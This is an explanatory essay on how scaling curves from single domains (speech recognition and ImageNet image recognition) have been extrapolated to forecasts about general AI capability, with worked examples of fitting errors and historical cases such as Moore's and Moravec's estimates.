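# Extrapolating from one domain's scaling curves to claims about general AI capability

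## What a scaling curve is, and the steps from a curve to a forecast

A scaling curve shows how the number of mistakes an AI system makes changes with the amount of data, model size and computing power used to train it. Researchers obtain one by training the same kind of system at several sizes, testing each version and plotting error against size. On many tasks the error falls along a smooth line, so measurements on small, cheap systems help predict how large, expensive ones will perform, and developers use these predictions to plan training runs.

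Since the early 2000s, people have also used such curves to argue that AI in general will, or will not, reach human level. The curves usually come from one domain, meaning one family of tasks with its own kind of data and tests, such as speech recognition or translation. The conclusions are about general capability, which is competence across most of the cognitive tasks people do. Drawing such a conclusion from one domain's curve requires several separate inferences.

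### Resources and errors

Modern AI systems learn from examples. A model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes those numbers until the function gives good outputs. Model size is the number of parameters. Training data are the examples, such as hours of transcribed speech, labelled photographs, or text, which language models process in short pieces called tokens. Computing power, or compute, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes.

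The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) approximates a language model's training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, since each token requires about six operations per parameter. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

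Error also comes in more than one form. One is loss, the average prediction error that training reduces. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and about 1.39 if it was 0.25. Another form is the error rate, the share of wrong answers on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a fixed way of scoring. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score near the top, so that it no longer separates them.

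### The power law, with and without a floor

The simplest formula for a scaling curve is the power law:

error = α·m^β

Here m is the resource, α is the error at m = 1, and the exponent β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. Each doubling of the resource cuts the error by the same proportion. On logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line with slope β.

The amount of a resource needed to reduce error depends heavily on the exponent. Halving the error takes 2^(1/|β|) times as much of the resource, which is four times as much if β is −0.5 and 1,024 times as much if β is −0.1. Real exponents tend to be small. Hestness, Narang and colleagues mostly found values between −0.07 and −0.35 in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), so halving the error takes from about 7 to about 20,000 times as much data.

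A pure power law heads towards zero error, and few real tasks allow that. Some photographs are too blurred for anyone to identify. Some test labels are wrong, so a perfect system would lose marks on them. The first half of a sentence does not fix the second half. A variant of the formula therefore adds a constant:

error = α·m^β + γ

The constant γ is the irreducible error, or floor, which remains however large m becomes. A floor makes the otherwise straight line on logarithmic axes flatten as the error approaches γ.

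A flat stretch, or plateau, can have other causes. With very little data, a system does no better than guessing, so its curve starts out flat. A shortage of some other resource can also flatten the curve. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld et al., 2019) found that when model size was fixed, extra data reduced error only down to a level that depended on the model's size. A larger model removes that kind of plateau. Over a short stretch of curve, however, this plateau can look the same as one caused by wrong test labels, which no amount of scaling removes.

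Curves can also have breaks, where the slope increases or decreases. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fits a formula designed for breaks, and *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that some curves fall, rise and fall again. Measurements taken before a break may show no sign of it.

### Why a good fit does not show where a curve ends

In an invented example, a postal service trains a system to read handwritten addresses. The system's true error, in per cent, is 5 + 45·x^−0.4, where x is the amount of training data in some convenient unit. The error has a floor of 5 per cent because one test envelope in twenty is illegible or carries the wrong label.

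The developers do not know this. They measure an error of 50% at x = 1 and 12.1% at x = 100, and fit a pure power law, 50·x^−0.31, through the two points. Then they check it at x = 10, where the power law predicts 24.6% and the true value is 22.9%. If the test has 1,000 envelopes, chance typically moves an error rate of that size by about 1.3 points, so the check looks like a success.

| Training data (x) | True curve, with floor | Fitted pure power law |
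|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 22.9% | 24.6% |
| 100 | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.2% | 0.7% |

At x = 1,000,000 the two curves differ by a factor of seven, but the power law underestimates how much data to budget for at much smaller values of x. It implies that about 1,000 units of data are enough to reach 6% error, while on the true curve it takes about 13,600. It also implies that about 3,700 units are enough to reach 4%, which is not achievable on the true curve with any amount of data.

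The fitted exponent is also wrong, at −0.31 instead of −0.4. Ignoring the floor made progress look both slower than it was and endless. The same distortion occurs in real data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that leaving out the floor can understate an exponent by a factor of two.

The data are often insufficient to estimate the floor γ reliably, so adding it to the formula may not solve the problem. Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, fitted the standard formula to simulated curves with no floor. The fitted floor ranged from 1% to 98% of the error, depending on the curve's shape. The closest fit also may not give the best forecast. In one image-recognition example from Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, curves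 with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 nearly coincided on the data used for fitting. The best fit had an exponent of −0.24, but later measurements were closer to the curve with −0.40.

Fits that match the data about equally well can give very different estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) constructed a data set on which the estimates from two almost equally good fits differed by a factor of 75 when extended to 300 times the measured range. On four real data sets, estimates from fits at least as good as the one from the standard procedure differed by factors of 14 to 146.

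Short extrapolations are much more accurate. Rosenfeld and colleagues predicted the error of full-size systems to within about 5% on average, using models with a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that curves from very small language models stayed accurate over roughly a tenfold increase in size. Beyond that, estimates from separate samples of training runs diverged because each sample implied a different floor. They conclude that estimates of the floor become reliable only once the curve has begun to flatten. The practical test of a fitted curve, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends, is to keep some larger runs out of the fit and check whether the curve predicts them.

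### Scaling curves and trends over time

A scaling curve has a resource on its horizontal axis, whereas a trend over time has the date there, as in a plot of each year's best benchmark score. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, shows a typical trend over time, in which a composite index of model capability has risen 14 points a year since the arrival of models that reason at length before answering.

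Such a trend combines the effects of growing resources and better methods. Training compute for leading language models grows fivefold each year, according to the same dashboard. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls severalfold each year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

Under the power law fitted in the postal example, error falls by 39% a year if the resource grows fivefold a year. If better methods also make each unit of resource go three times as far each year, the effective growth is fifteenfold and error falls by 57% a year. If budgets then stop growing and only the methods improve, error falls by 29% a year. The scaling curve is the same in all three cases. Anyone who extends the 57% trend is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that spending will keep growing as before.

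It is hard to separate past gains from better methods from those due to more compute. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models. They attribute most of the rest to innovations whose benefit grows with compute, above all the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If they are right, some of the apparent progress in methods would not have appeared without the increase in compute.

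### The five steps

A forecast about AI in general that starts from one domain's curve needs up to five steps:

1. Extend the curve. The forecaster assumes that the line continues past the last measurement. This fails if a break, a plateau or the floor lies in the stretch that nobody has measured.
2. Turn error into ability. The forecaster treats a lower loss or error rate as a skill, such as reading addresses as well as a postal clerk. This fails if the errors that remain fall on the cases that the skill most depends on.
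3. Go from test to real use. The forecaster expects the skill to appear outside the benchmark. This fails if real work contains difficulties that the test leaves out, such as wet envelopes and streets built last month.
4. Go from one domain to others. The forecaster takes progress on addresses as a sign of progress on contracts, diagnoses or research. This fails if the other domains lack what made the first one improve, for example plentiful data or answers that are easy to check.
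5. Attach a date or cost. The forecaster says when the result will arrive or what it will take. This fails if money, chips or data arrive later, or cost more, than the forecaster supposed.

Few uses of a curve need all five steps. A developer deciding whether to double a training set needs only the first step, over a short distance, and an estimate of cost. Someone who predicts from the postal curve that machines will do all office work by a certain year needs all five. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five held would be about a third.

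Pessimistic forecasts rely on the same steps. Someone who sees speech recognition level off and concludes that AI has reached its limits is assuming that the curve will stay flat and that the same is true of other domains, and either assumption could be wrong.

One step from a curve to a forecast can be correct while a later one fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scaling laws as "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". It adds that they predict technical measures, which may not reflect how valuable a model is to users. Its example is GPT-4.5, a language model whose technical gains were in line with scaling laws but which OpenAI discontinued.

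The later sections judge each historical case by these five steps.

### Shape, rate and level

In step four, "other domains will follow" can mean three things. It can mean that their curves have the same shape, for instance a power law with a floor. It can mean that they improve at the same rate, with the same exponent or the same yearly gain. Or it can mean that they are at the same level, so that a system as good as a professional at one task is about as good as a professional at the others.

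None of these implies the next. Suppose error on addresses follows 50·x^−0.3 and error on doctors' notes follows 50·x^−0.1, where x is the amount of data. Both curves are power laws, but at x = 1,000 the system misreads 6% of addresses and 25% of notes. If both exponents were −0.3 but the notes started with ten times the error, the curves would have the same shape and rate, but the system would still need about 2,150 times as much data on notes to match its performance on addresses.

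Similarity in the shape of scaling curves across domains has the most evidence behind it but is the least useful for forecasting. Hestness and colleagues found power laws in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. Barkeshli and colleagues also found them in models trained to predict random walks on random graphs, where there is no meaning to understand and the data contain no power law. Because power laws appear even in that setting, finding them in several domains is only weak evidence about general capability.

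Claims about rate are more useful but much less well supported. Exponents differ between domains, and in the image experiments of Hestness and colleagues they differed even between two ways of scoring the same classifiers. Levels of performance are even harder to compare, since a 5% error rate may be better than a trained person manages in one job and dangerous in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it unclear how far gains will extend to domains where data are scarcer and performance is hard to assess. A forecast that AI in general will reach human level needs a claim about level, or a starting point and a rate for each domain it covers.

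## Speech recognition: error rates against hours of training data

In an early case of such extrapolation, the speech engineer Roger Moore extended a scaling curve in 2003 to estimate how much data a machine would need to recognize speech as well as people do. He estimated at least hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, and perhaps 10 million. Developers have since trained systems on amounts in that range, so we can compare his forecast with what happened.

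The usual measure is word error rate. Researchers count the words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, and divide the total by the number of words spoken. If someone says "recognize speech" and the system writes "wreck a nice beach", it has made two substitutions and two insertions on two spoken words, which is an error rate of 200%.

When Moore wrote, machines were far behind people. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) collected results for both on the same or similar material. On Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations between strangers, the machine error rate was 43% and the human rate about 4%. On newspaper sentences with car noise added, the rates were 12.8% and about 1%. Lippmann used the best machine result for each test, and no single system could have matched all those scores, so the real gap was probably wider.

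### Moore's extrapolation

In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Moore first estimated that people hear about 1,000 hours of speech by the age of two, 10,000 by ten and 150,000 by eighty. The adult figures are rough because they rest on guesses about how long people spend in conversation or listening to radio and television.

For machines he used two studies by Lamel and colleagues, who had trained the same kind of recogniser on different amounts of speech. In the study from 2000, which used broadcast news, another speech recogniser had produced the training transcripts. The error rate fell from 26.4% with 8 hours of training speech to 21.0% with 140 hours. Plotted against the logarithm of the hours, the five measurements lie almost exactly on a straight line:

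error (%) = 30.5 − 4.34·log₁₀(hours)

This least-squares fit is within 0.2 points of every measurement. Each tenfold increase in data removes about 4.3 points of error, and the line reaches zero error at about 10 million hours. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers used closed captions to filter out bad transcripts, and the same calculation gives about 3 million hours. Moore's first estimate was the range between these two figures. From the 2002 study, he estimated 600,000 to 800,000 hours. Together, his estimates range from 4 to 70 human lifetimes of listening. Trained on the 10,000 hours of speech that a ten-year-old has heard, a machine would still get 10% to 20% of words wrong.

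Despite the good fit, the data give little indication of how many hours of training would bring the error rate to zero. In the 2002 study, one series used transcripts made by people and had error rates of 53.1% at 0.2 hours, 33.3% at 1 hour, 20.7% at 33 hours, 19.1% at 67 hours and 18.0% at 123 hours. A line through the 1-hour and 123-hour points reaches zero near 35,000 hours, a line through the 33-hour and 123-hour points near 800,000, and a least-squares fit to all five points at only 2,700. The points do not lie on a straight line, so the estimate depends on which of them the forecaster uses.

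The extrapolation also depends on the formula. A straight line against log hours lowers the error rate by a fixed number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in hours, so it eventually predicts a negative error rate, which a power law never does. The line fitted to the 2000 study predicts that error will halve from 21.0% to 10.5% at about 40,000 hours, while a power law through the first and last points of the same data predicts this at about 800,000 hours.

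A zero error rate was also the wrong target for a comparison with people, who make mistakes too. With a 4% target, the two lines from the 2000 study give about 360,000 and 1.3 million hours, roughly an eighth of the original figures.

Moore considered the exact numbers less important than the conclusion he drew from them. Current techniques seemed to need 100 to 1,000 times as much data as a person, so he argued that collecting more would not be a satisfactory way to reach human performance. He thought the field needed "a change in approach that would alter the slope".

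### The plateau of the 2000s

For several years afterwards, the pessimistic half of this seemed right. In a review titled *Reaching over the gap*, Scharenborg (2007) described machine performance as "asymptoting to a level that falls short of human performance" and wrote that more training data would not be expected to bring it even close to human level. Scharenborg cited Moore's work for that expectation, so the review is not independent support for it.

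Moore also ran surveys of researchers at a leading speech recognition workshop, asking them to put dates on possible future events. Moore (2005), in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, reports that the organisers had kept the 1997 answers out of print because they worried about the effect on funders. One respondent had answered every question with "in 10 years", adding that this had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for the next 25. Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, give the answers from all five surveys to the question of when machines would be as accurate as the average human transcriber:

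| Survey | Median year | Share answering "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2020 | 9% |
| 2003 | 2030 | 19% |
| 2009 | 2035 | 19% |
| 2015 | 2030 | 4% |
| 2021 | 2030 | 0% |

Between 1997 and 2009 the expected date moved back by 15 years in 12. The 2021 figures come from only 21 people.

In 2003, nearly all speech recognisers used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of short sound units and estimate how likely each unit is to produce the recorded sound. That year, 41% of survey respondents thought that most systems would never completely abandon these models, compared with none in 2021. Many of the experts who saw slow progress were therefore also assuming that the method would stay the same.

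The writer Robert Fortner gave the boldest reading of the plateau in the essay *Rest in Peas* (2010), which announced the "unrecognized death" of speech recognition. Fortner wrote that accuracy on conversational speech had stopped at about 80% in 2001 and that extra data or computing power made no difference. Fortner then extended the argument to AI in general. People had expected speech recognition to lead to intelligent machines, but it now appeared that a computer would need to be intelligent before it could recognise speech. On this view, the plateau also undermined the claim that AI would arrive soon.

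Speech Technology Magazine's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* called the essay "provocative, yet poorly informed" and compared it to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners cannot reach the moon. The reply defended the usefulness of the existing technology but did not dispute that accuracy had stalled.

The evidence for the stall itself had a weakness. Fortner's chart showed a trend over time, and by Fortner's own account the work behind it had wound down. By 2010 the US standards institute NIST had stopped testing conversational recognition, and the US defence research agency DARPA had moved its money elsewhere. According to the essay, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University checked again in 2006 and found no change. But a flat trend while funding and testing were declining is weak evidence about what a renewed effort or a new method could do.

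### Deep learning and a steeper curve

The new method was deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. These networks first replaced parts of the older systems and later most of each system. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes how the error rate on Switchboard fell from 14% to 8.0%, then 6.6% and then 5.8% within a few years.

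A system from the Chinese technology company Baidu gives a scaling curve for the new approach. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, trained a neural network to go from a picture of the sound's frequencies to letters, with a separate language model to help choose between possible transcripts. They kept the network at 68 million parameters and varied the data:

| Hours of training speech | Error, regular test | Error, noisy test |
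|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 20.4% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

"Deep Speech 2" describes the relationship between training data and error rate as a power law in which ten times as much data cuts the error by about 40%. That matches the results from 1,200 to 12,000 hours. The first tenfold increase, from 120 to 1,200 hours, cut the error by more than half, so the curve was already flattening. Dario Amodei later drew a much wider inference from results like these, which a later section covers.

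In the data Moore used, a tenfold increase in training hours cut the error by only 17% to 22% over the larger training sets. The tests differ, so their error levels are not comparable, but the slope seems to have changed in the way he had asked for.

Moore's straight-line extrapolation would have failed here too, in both directions. A line against log hours through the first two results on the regular test reaches zero error near 9,400 hours, but the actual error at 12,000 hours was 8.5%. A line through the last two results reaches zero at about 3.2 million hours, which is within the range Moore calculated for the older technology. Hours to zero error is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods, because it depends so heavily on where on the curve the forecaster measures the slope.

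The Baidu team also compared their best system with paid online workers, taking the better of two human transcripts for each clip. On clearly recorded audiobooks from the LibriSpeech collection, the machine got 5.3% of words wrong and the workers 5.8%. The machine's error rate was 21.8% on speech recorded in noisy real-world settings, compared with 11.8% for the workers, and 17.6% on English spoken with continental European accents, compared with 12.8%.

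Deep Speech 2 suggested, based on its audiobook result, that a general system probably had little room left to improve on clean read speech. That forecast was wrong. Within seven years, the best error rate on that test had fallen by another 73%, to 1.4%.

### Claims of human parity on the telephone

In October 2016 a team at Microsoft announced that its system transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as people did. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, measured the system's error rate at 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives. To measure the human error rate, they added the test recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription service without telling the transcribers. The service's error rates were 5.9% and 11.3%.

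The human error rate was worth measuring again because the 4% figure the field had quoted for years came from a "personal communication" whose basis nobody could trace.

Saon and colleagues at IBM repeated the human measurement with more care. Three experienced transcribers listened to the recordings several times, and a fourth checked their work. The lowest human error rate was 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's new system scored 5.5% and 10.3%, close to the human result on Switchboard but well behind it on CallHome. Whether a machine had reached human level on CallHome therefore depended on whether it was compared with ordinary commercial transcription or with careful work by a good transcriber.

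Of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test, 36 also appeared in the training data, so the system was tested mostly on voices it had been trained on. The training data included little speech like CallHome's, which is harder to transcribe because it consists of relaxed talk between people who know each other. The best human transcriber's error rate was only a little higher on CallHome than on Switchboard, but the machine's nearly doubled, so its performance on one test of telephone English did not carry over to another.

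The IBM system learned the sounds of speech from about 1,975 hours of recordings, less than a hundredth of Moore's lowest estimate. Nearly all the recordings came from Switchboard and a similar collection called Fisher, which date from the 1990s and early 2000s. Xiong and colleagues, who also relied on these collections, credit their progress to careful engineering of neural networks. So the plateau on this task ended mainly because researchers made better use of the kind of data they already had.

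### Whisper and 680,000 hours

OpenAI took the other route with Whisper. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained a standard transformer on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and whatever transcripts came with it. About 117,000 hours were in languages other than English, and another 125,000 were foreign speech paired with English translations, which leaves roughly 438,000 hours of English transcription.

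To see how much the quantity mattered, they trained a medium-sized model on samples of the data:

| Hours of training data, all languages | Error, English | Error, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

The English figures are averages over 12 test sets. Most of the improvement came within the first 54,486 hours of training data, of which about 35,000 would have been English transcription. Multiplying the data by 12.5 after that lowered the error rate by one more percentage point.

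Radford and colleagues offer two explanations for the flattening. The model may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to use all the data, or speech recognition may be near the limit of what more data can improve. For English, they also suggest that the system was approaching human-level accuracy, so little error remained to remove. On 25 varied recordings, professional transcribers working without software were more accurate than Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point.

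The large data set also made Whisper more accurate on varied recordings, a benefit that a single test score would not show. Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, a Meta system trained on LibriSpeech, both got 2.7% of words wrong on clean LibriSpeech recordings. On the other test sets, wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. Radford and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons with people had measured two different abilities, because the machines had trained on material much like the test and the people had not.

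Hours of training data may not be the right horizontal axis for these curves, because they don't measure how varied the recordings are. Amodei and colleagues had already suspected that the range of speakers, places and microphones mattered as much as the number of hours. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) credits Whisper's results to both scale and diversity. Ten thousand hours of audiobooks and ten thousand hours of assorted internet audio count as the same amount of data on Moore's graph, but they would not produce equally useful systems.

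### Noise, accents and other languages

Understanding speech in noise was long one of people's clearest advantages over machines. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, tested British listeners against versions of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. They added either pub noise or a steady hiss with the frequency profile of speech, and some of the speakers wore cotton face masks. According to UZH News' *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, the newest system, Whisper large-v3, beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it matched them. The listeners did better than the other systems.

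People and Whisper made different kinds of errors. When people could not make out a sentence, they tended to write down fragments of it, while Whisper tended to write a complete, grammatical sentence with invented content in the gaps. Whisper's errors are worse in a doctor's notes or a court record because the reader cannot tell from the text that anything is wrong, so two transcripts with the same error rate are not necessarily equally useful.

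Accuracy remains uneven across accents and dialects. In tests by Radford and colleagues, the large Whisper model got 3.9% of words wrong on read newspaper text and 16.2% on interviews with speakers of regional African American English. The two tests also differ in style, since the interviews are spontaneous speech. Whisper's error rate on the interviews was less than half that of wav2vec 2.0.

The amount of training data explains much of the difference in Whisper's error rates between languages. Radford and colleagues found that error halved for every 16-fold increase in training hours, an exponent of −0.25. A language with 1/256 of another's data would on average have four times the error. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean had higher error rates than this trend predicts. The researchers suggest that these languages may gain less from the mostly Indo-European training data, that the way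 the model splits up text may suit them badly, or that their recordings may be of lower quality.

Which model makes fewer errors can depend on the recordings, as shown by work on Telugu, a language with tens of millions of speakers. In *A comparative analysis of pretrained Wav2Vec XLSR-53 and Whisper-Small models*, a small Whisper model had an error rate of 14.0% on a combined set of Telugu speech with added noise, compared with 19.6% for a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0. The multilingual relative did better on one of the three collections in that set. Chodroff thinks considerable challenges remain in almost all languages other than English.

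### Moore's numbers and his conclusion

At first sight, Moore's numbers look good. Whisper's 680,000 hours of training data fall between his figures of 600,000 and 800,000. According to UZH News, Whisper large-v3 was trained on more than 500 years of continuous speech. That is about 4.4 million hours, which falls between his figures of 3 million and 10 million.

This is mostly coincidence. His lines projected how many hours of data would nearly eliminate errors, but Whisper's average error rate in English was still 9.9% at 681,070 hours. The Whisper totals also cover many languages, while each of his estimates came from a single recognition task. Developers chose these totals because the data were available, and nobody has shown that a smaller amount would have failed. On particular tests, systems approached or surpassed human transcribers with far less data. IBM's came close to its best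 transcriber on Switchboard with about 2,000 hours, and Baidu's beat paid workers on audiobooks with 12,000.

The hours of training data needed depend on the method and on how wide a range of speech the system must handle, so there was no single number for Moore to find. His estimate of how much more speech machines need than people has held up better. Large-v3 was trained on about 440 times as much speech as the ten-year-old in his comparison had heard, which is within his range of two to three orders of magnitude.

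He was right that the field needed a method with a steeper slope, and he said so when many of his colleagues doubted that the standard method would ever go away. It is still unknown whether he was also right that more data alone would have failed with hidden Markov models, since none of these results shows how such a system would perform with 680,000 hours of training data.

The advice that others drew from his work fared worse. Scharenborg's review described hopes that knowledge of human listening would supply the "structured models" that recognisers lacked. Deep Speech 2 and Whisper instead used less built-in knowledge of speech and much more data. Once the method had changed, collecting more recordings became one of the best ways to improve recognisers.

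Fortner's forecast was wrong about speech recognition, because the plateau ended. Its inference from speech to AI in general was also wrong. Whisper came close to the accuracy of professional transcribers after training only to transcribe, translate and label speech, so near-human transcription neither required nor produced a machine with general capability.

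## Image recognition: ImageNet progress and what it carried over to

Five years before Moore's estimate for speech, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the human eye to estimate how much computing power would match a whole brain, and when that much power would be cheap. From 2012, neural networks made rapid progress on an image test called ImageNet. Researchers commonly extrapolated from this test in a similar way, assuming that a better ImageNet score meant better performance on other visual tasks.

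### Moravec's retina calculation

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood it well, and robot vision programs did similar work. The retina checks about a million points of an image for edges and movement, about ten times a second. A program needed about 100 computer instructions for each check. The rest is multiplication:

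- Retina: 1 million points × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second.
- Brain: about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so 1 billion × 100,000 = 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second.

Moravec then extended the trend in the price of computing and concluded that a machine of this power would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

This is a date for hardware, and it applies to AI only if software keeps up. In his 1998 article, Moravec assumed that AI programs improve at the same pace as researchers' computers. His evidence came from vision, speech recognition, reading printed text and chess. He blamed AI's slow progress between 1960 and 1990 on AI researchers' computers, which had stayed at about a million instructions per second throughout.

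In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected to Moravec's choice of examples. He said many AI researchers had avoided the fields those examples came from because they seemed limited by computing power, and had chosen fields that seemed limited by how much a program knew, where faster computers would not necessarily help. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both great computing power and a great deal of accumulated knowledge. He accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous computers, but thought computing power determined the pace of progress at the time.

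About a year later, Moravec wrote in the article *Rise of the Robots* that it would count against the assumption if robots with enough computing power to match the whole brain still lacked some human or animal skill, because brains must then have an ability that computers lack. He expected robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

The brain figure is very uncertain. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls an estimate of 10^12 operations per second from the 1970s and one of 10^13 from the 1980s, which scaled up from the retina by neuron count instead of volume. Anders Sandberg, another commentator on the 1998 article, counted signals between groups of brain cells and reached 10^16. But these differences hardly affect the forecast date. Computer performance was doubling every year in the late 1990s, and at that pace a hundredfold error shifts the date by less than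 seven years.

A bigger omission is the computation needed for learning, since Moravec estimated only what it takes to run a finished mind. At 10^14 operations per second, a computer would take about 32,000 years to perform the 10^26 operations of today's largest training runs. Moravec did expect factories to train robots on larger machines, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, but even one of those would need about 32 years.

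### The ImageNet challenge

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs, which online workers sorted into more than 20,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that ImageNet's creators ran on part of the collection from 2010. Contestants trained their systems on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, including 120 breeds of dog. The organisers then tested the systems on 100,000 new photographs, each with one official label. A system could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

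*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists these winning results:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A system without deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

As in speech recognition, the large drop in error came with a switch to deep neural networks. AlexNet, trained on graphics processors, was a convolutional network, which checks every part of an image for the same small patterns.

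Between 2010 and 2017, the ImageNet error rate fell by an average of about 30% a year. Unusually for a trend over time, the training set stayed about the same size, although the organisers replaced some of the categories in the early years. The gains came mainly from better network designs and more computing power, so they do not show what effect more photographs would have had.

### The comparison with people

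Russakovsky and colleagues based the contest's human error rate of 5.1% on a single annotator, who practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test at about one a minute. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 and labelled 258, got 12.0% wrong.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94%, the first published result to beat the better annotator. On a sample of 1,500 photographs, chance typically moves a rate of 5% by about 0.6 points, so a lead of 0.16 points means little. The researchers also cautioned that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

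A system can overtake a person on ImageNet while still missing things that anyone would see, because the test rewards detailed knowledge of 1,000 categories. Of the better human annotator's errors, 37% came from confusing similar breeds or species, and another 24% from forgetting that a category was on the list. GoogLeNet was good at telling dogs apart, but 21% of its errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and 13% involved photographs with colour filters. None of the annotator's errors came from an object being small or thin.

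### More photographs and larger models

Google researchers studied the effect of more data using an in-house collection of 300 million photographs. About 20% of its labels were wrong, according to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021). *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) compared networks trained on the full collection with ones trained on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million photographs. The researchers then adapted each network to object detection, which means drawing a box around each object as well as naming it.

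The detection score rose with the logarithm of the number of photographs, so each tenfold increase in data added about the same number of points. Like Moore's line for speech, this trend cannot continue forever. The measurements cover only a thirtyfold range of dataset sizes, and the network may have been too small for the largest samples. According to *How much data do you need?* (2024), making full use of the 300 million photographs requires higher-capacity models.

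Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, varied model size, data and compute together. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Their models had from 5 million to 2 billion parameters, and their training sets had from 1 million to 3 billion images. For each amount of compute they took the best result, and over a more than hundredfold range the error followed a power law. At both ends the curve was flatter, so they fitted this formula:

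error = a·(C + d)^−b + c

C is the training compute, a and b are constants, and c is the floor. The constant d flattens the curve at low compute, where a pure power law would predict an error above 100%. Real models' error stays below 100% because even a system that always names the most common category is sometimes right.

Zhai and colleagues attributed the floor c to ImageNet itself, but some individual models stopped improving because they lacked data or parameters. When one of the larger models was trained on 30 million images, its error never fell below 27% in a test that gave it ten examples of each ImageNet category. With more training images, it reached 19%. The smallest model gained nothing from extra training images.

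### Label errors and the floor

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, had already examined the test for this problem. They found three main faults in its labels:

- Many photographs show several objects, but only one counts as correct. A desk with a monitor, keyboard and computer has one official answer.
- The original annotators judged one proposed label at a time, so they accepted "passenger car" for a school bus.
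- Some categories are duplicates. ImageNet has separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook".

These faults matter more when a system gets only one guess, as in most later research. Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for the 50,000 photographs researchers use for testing, and allowed several correct answers per photograph. They dropped 3,163 photographs that ended up with no label. On the rest, the original labels agreed with the new ones only 90.02% of the time, and two existing systems agreed with the new labels slightly more often than that.

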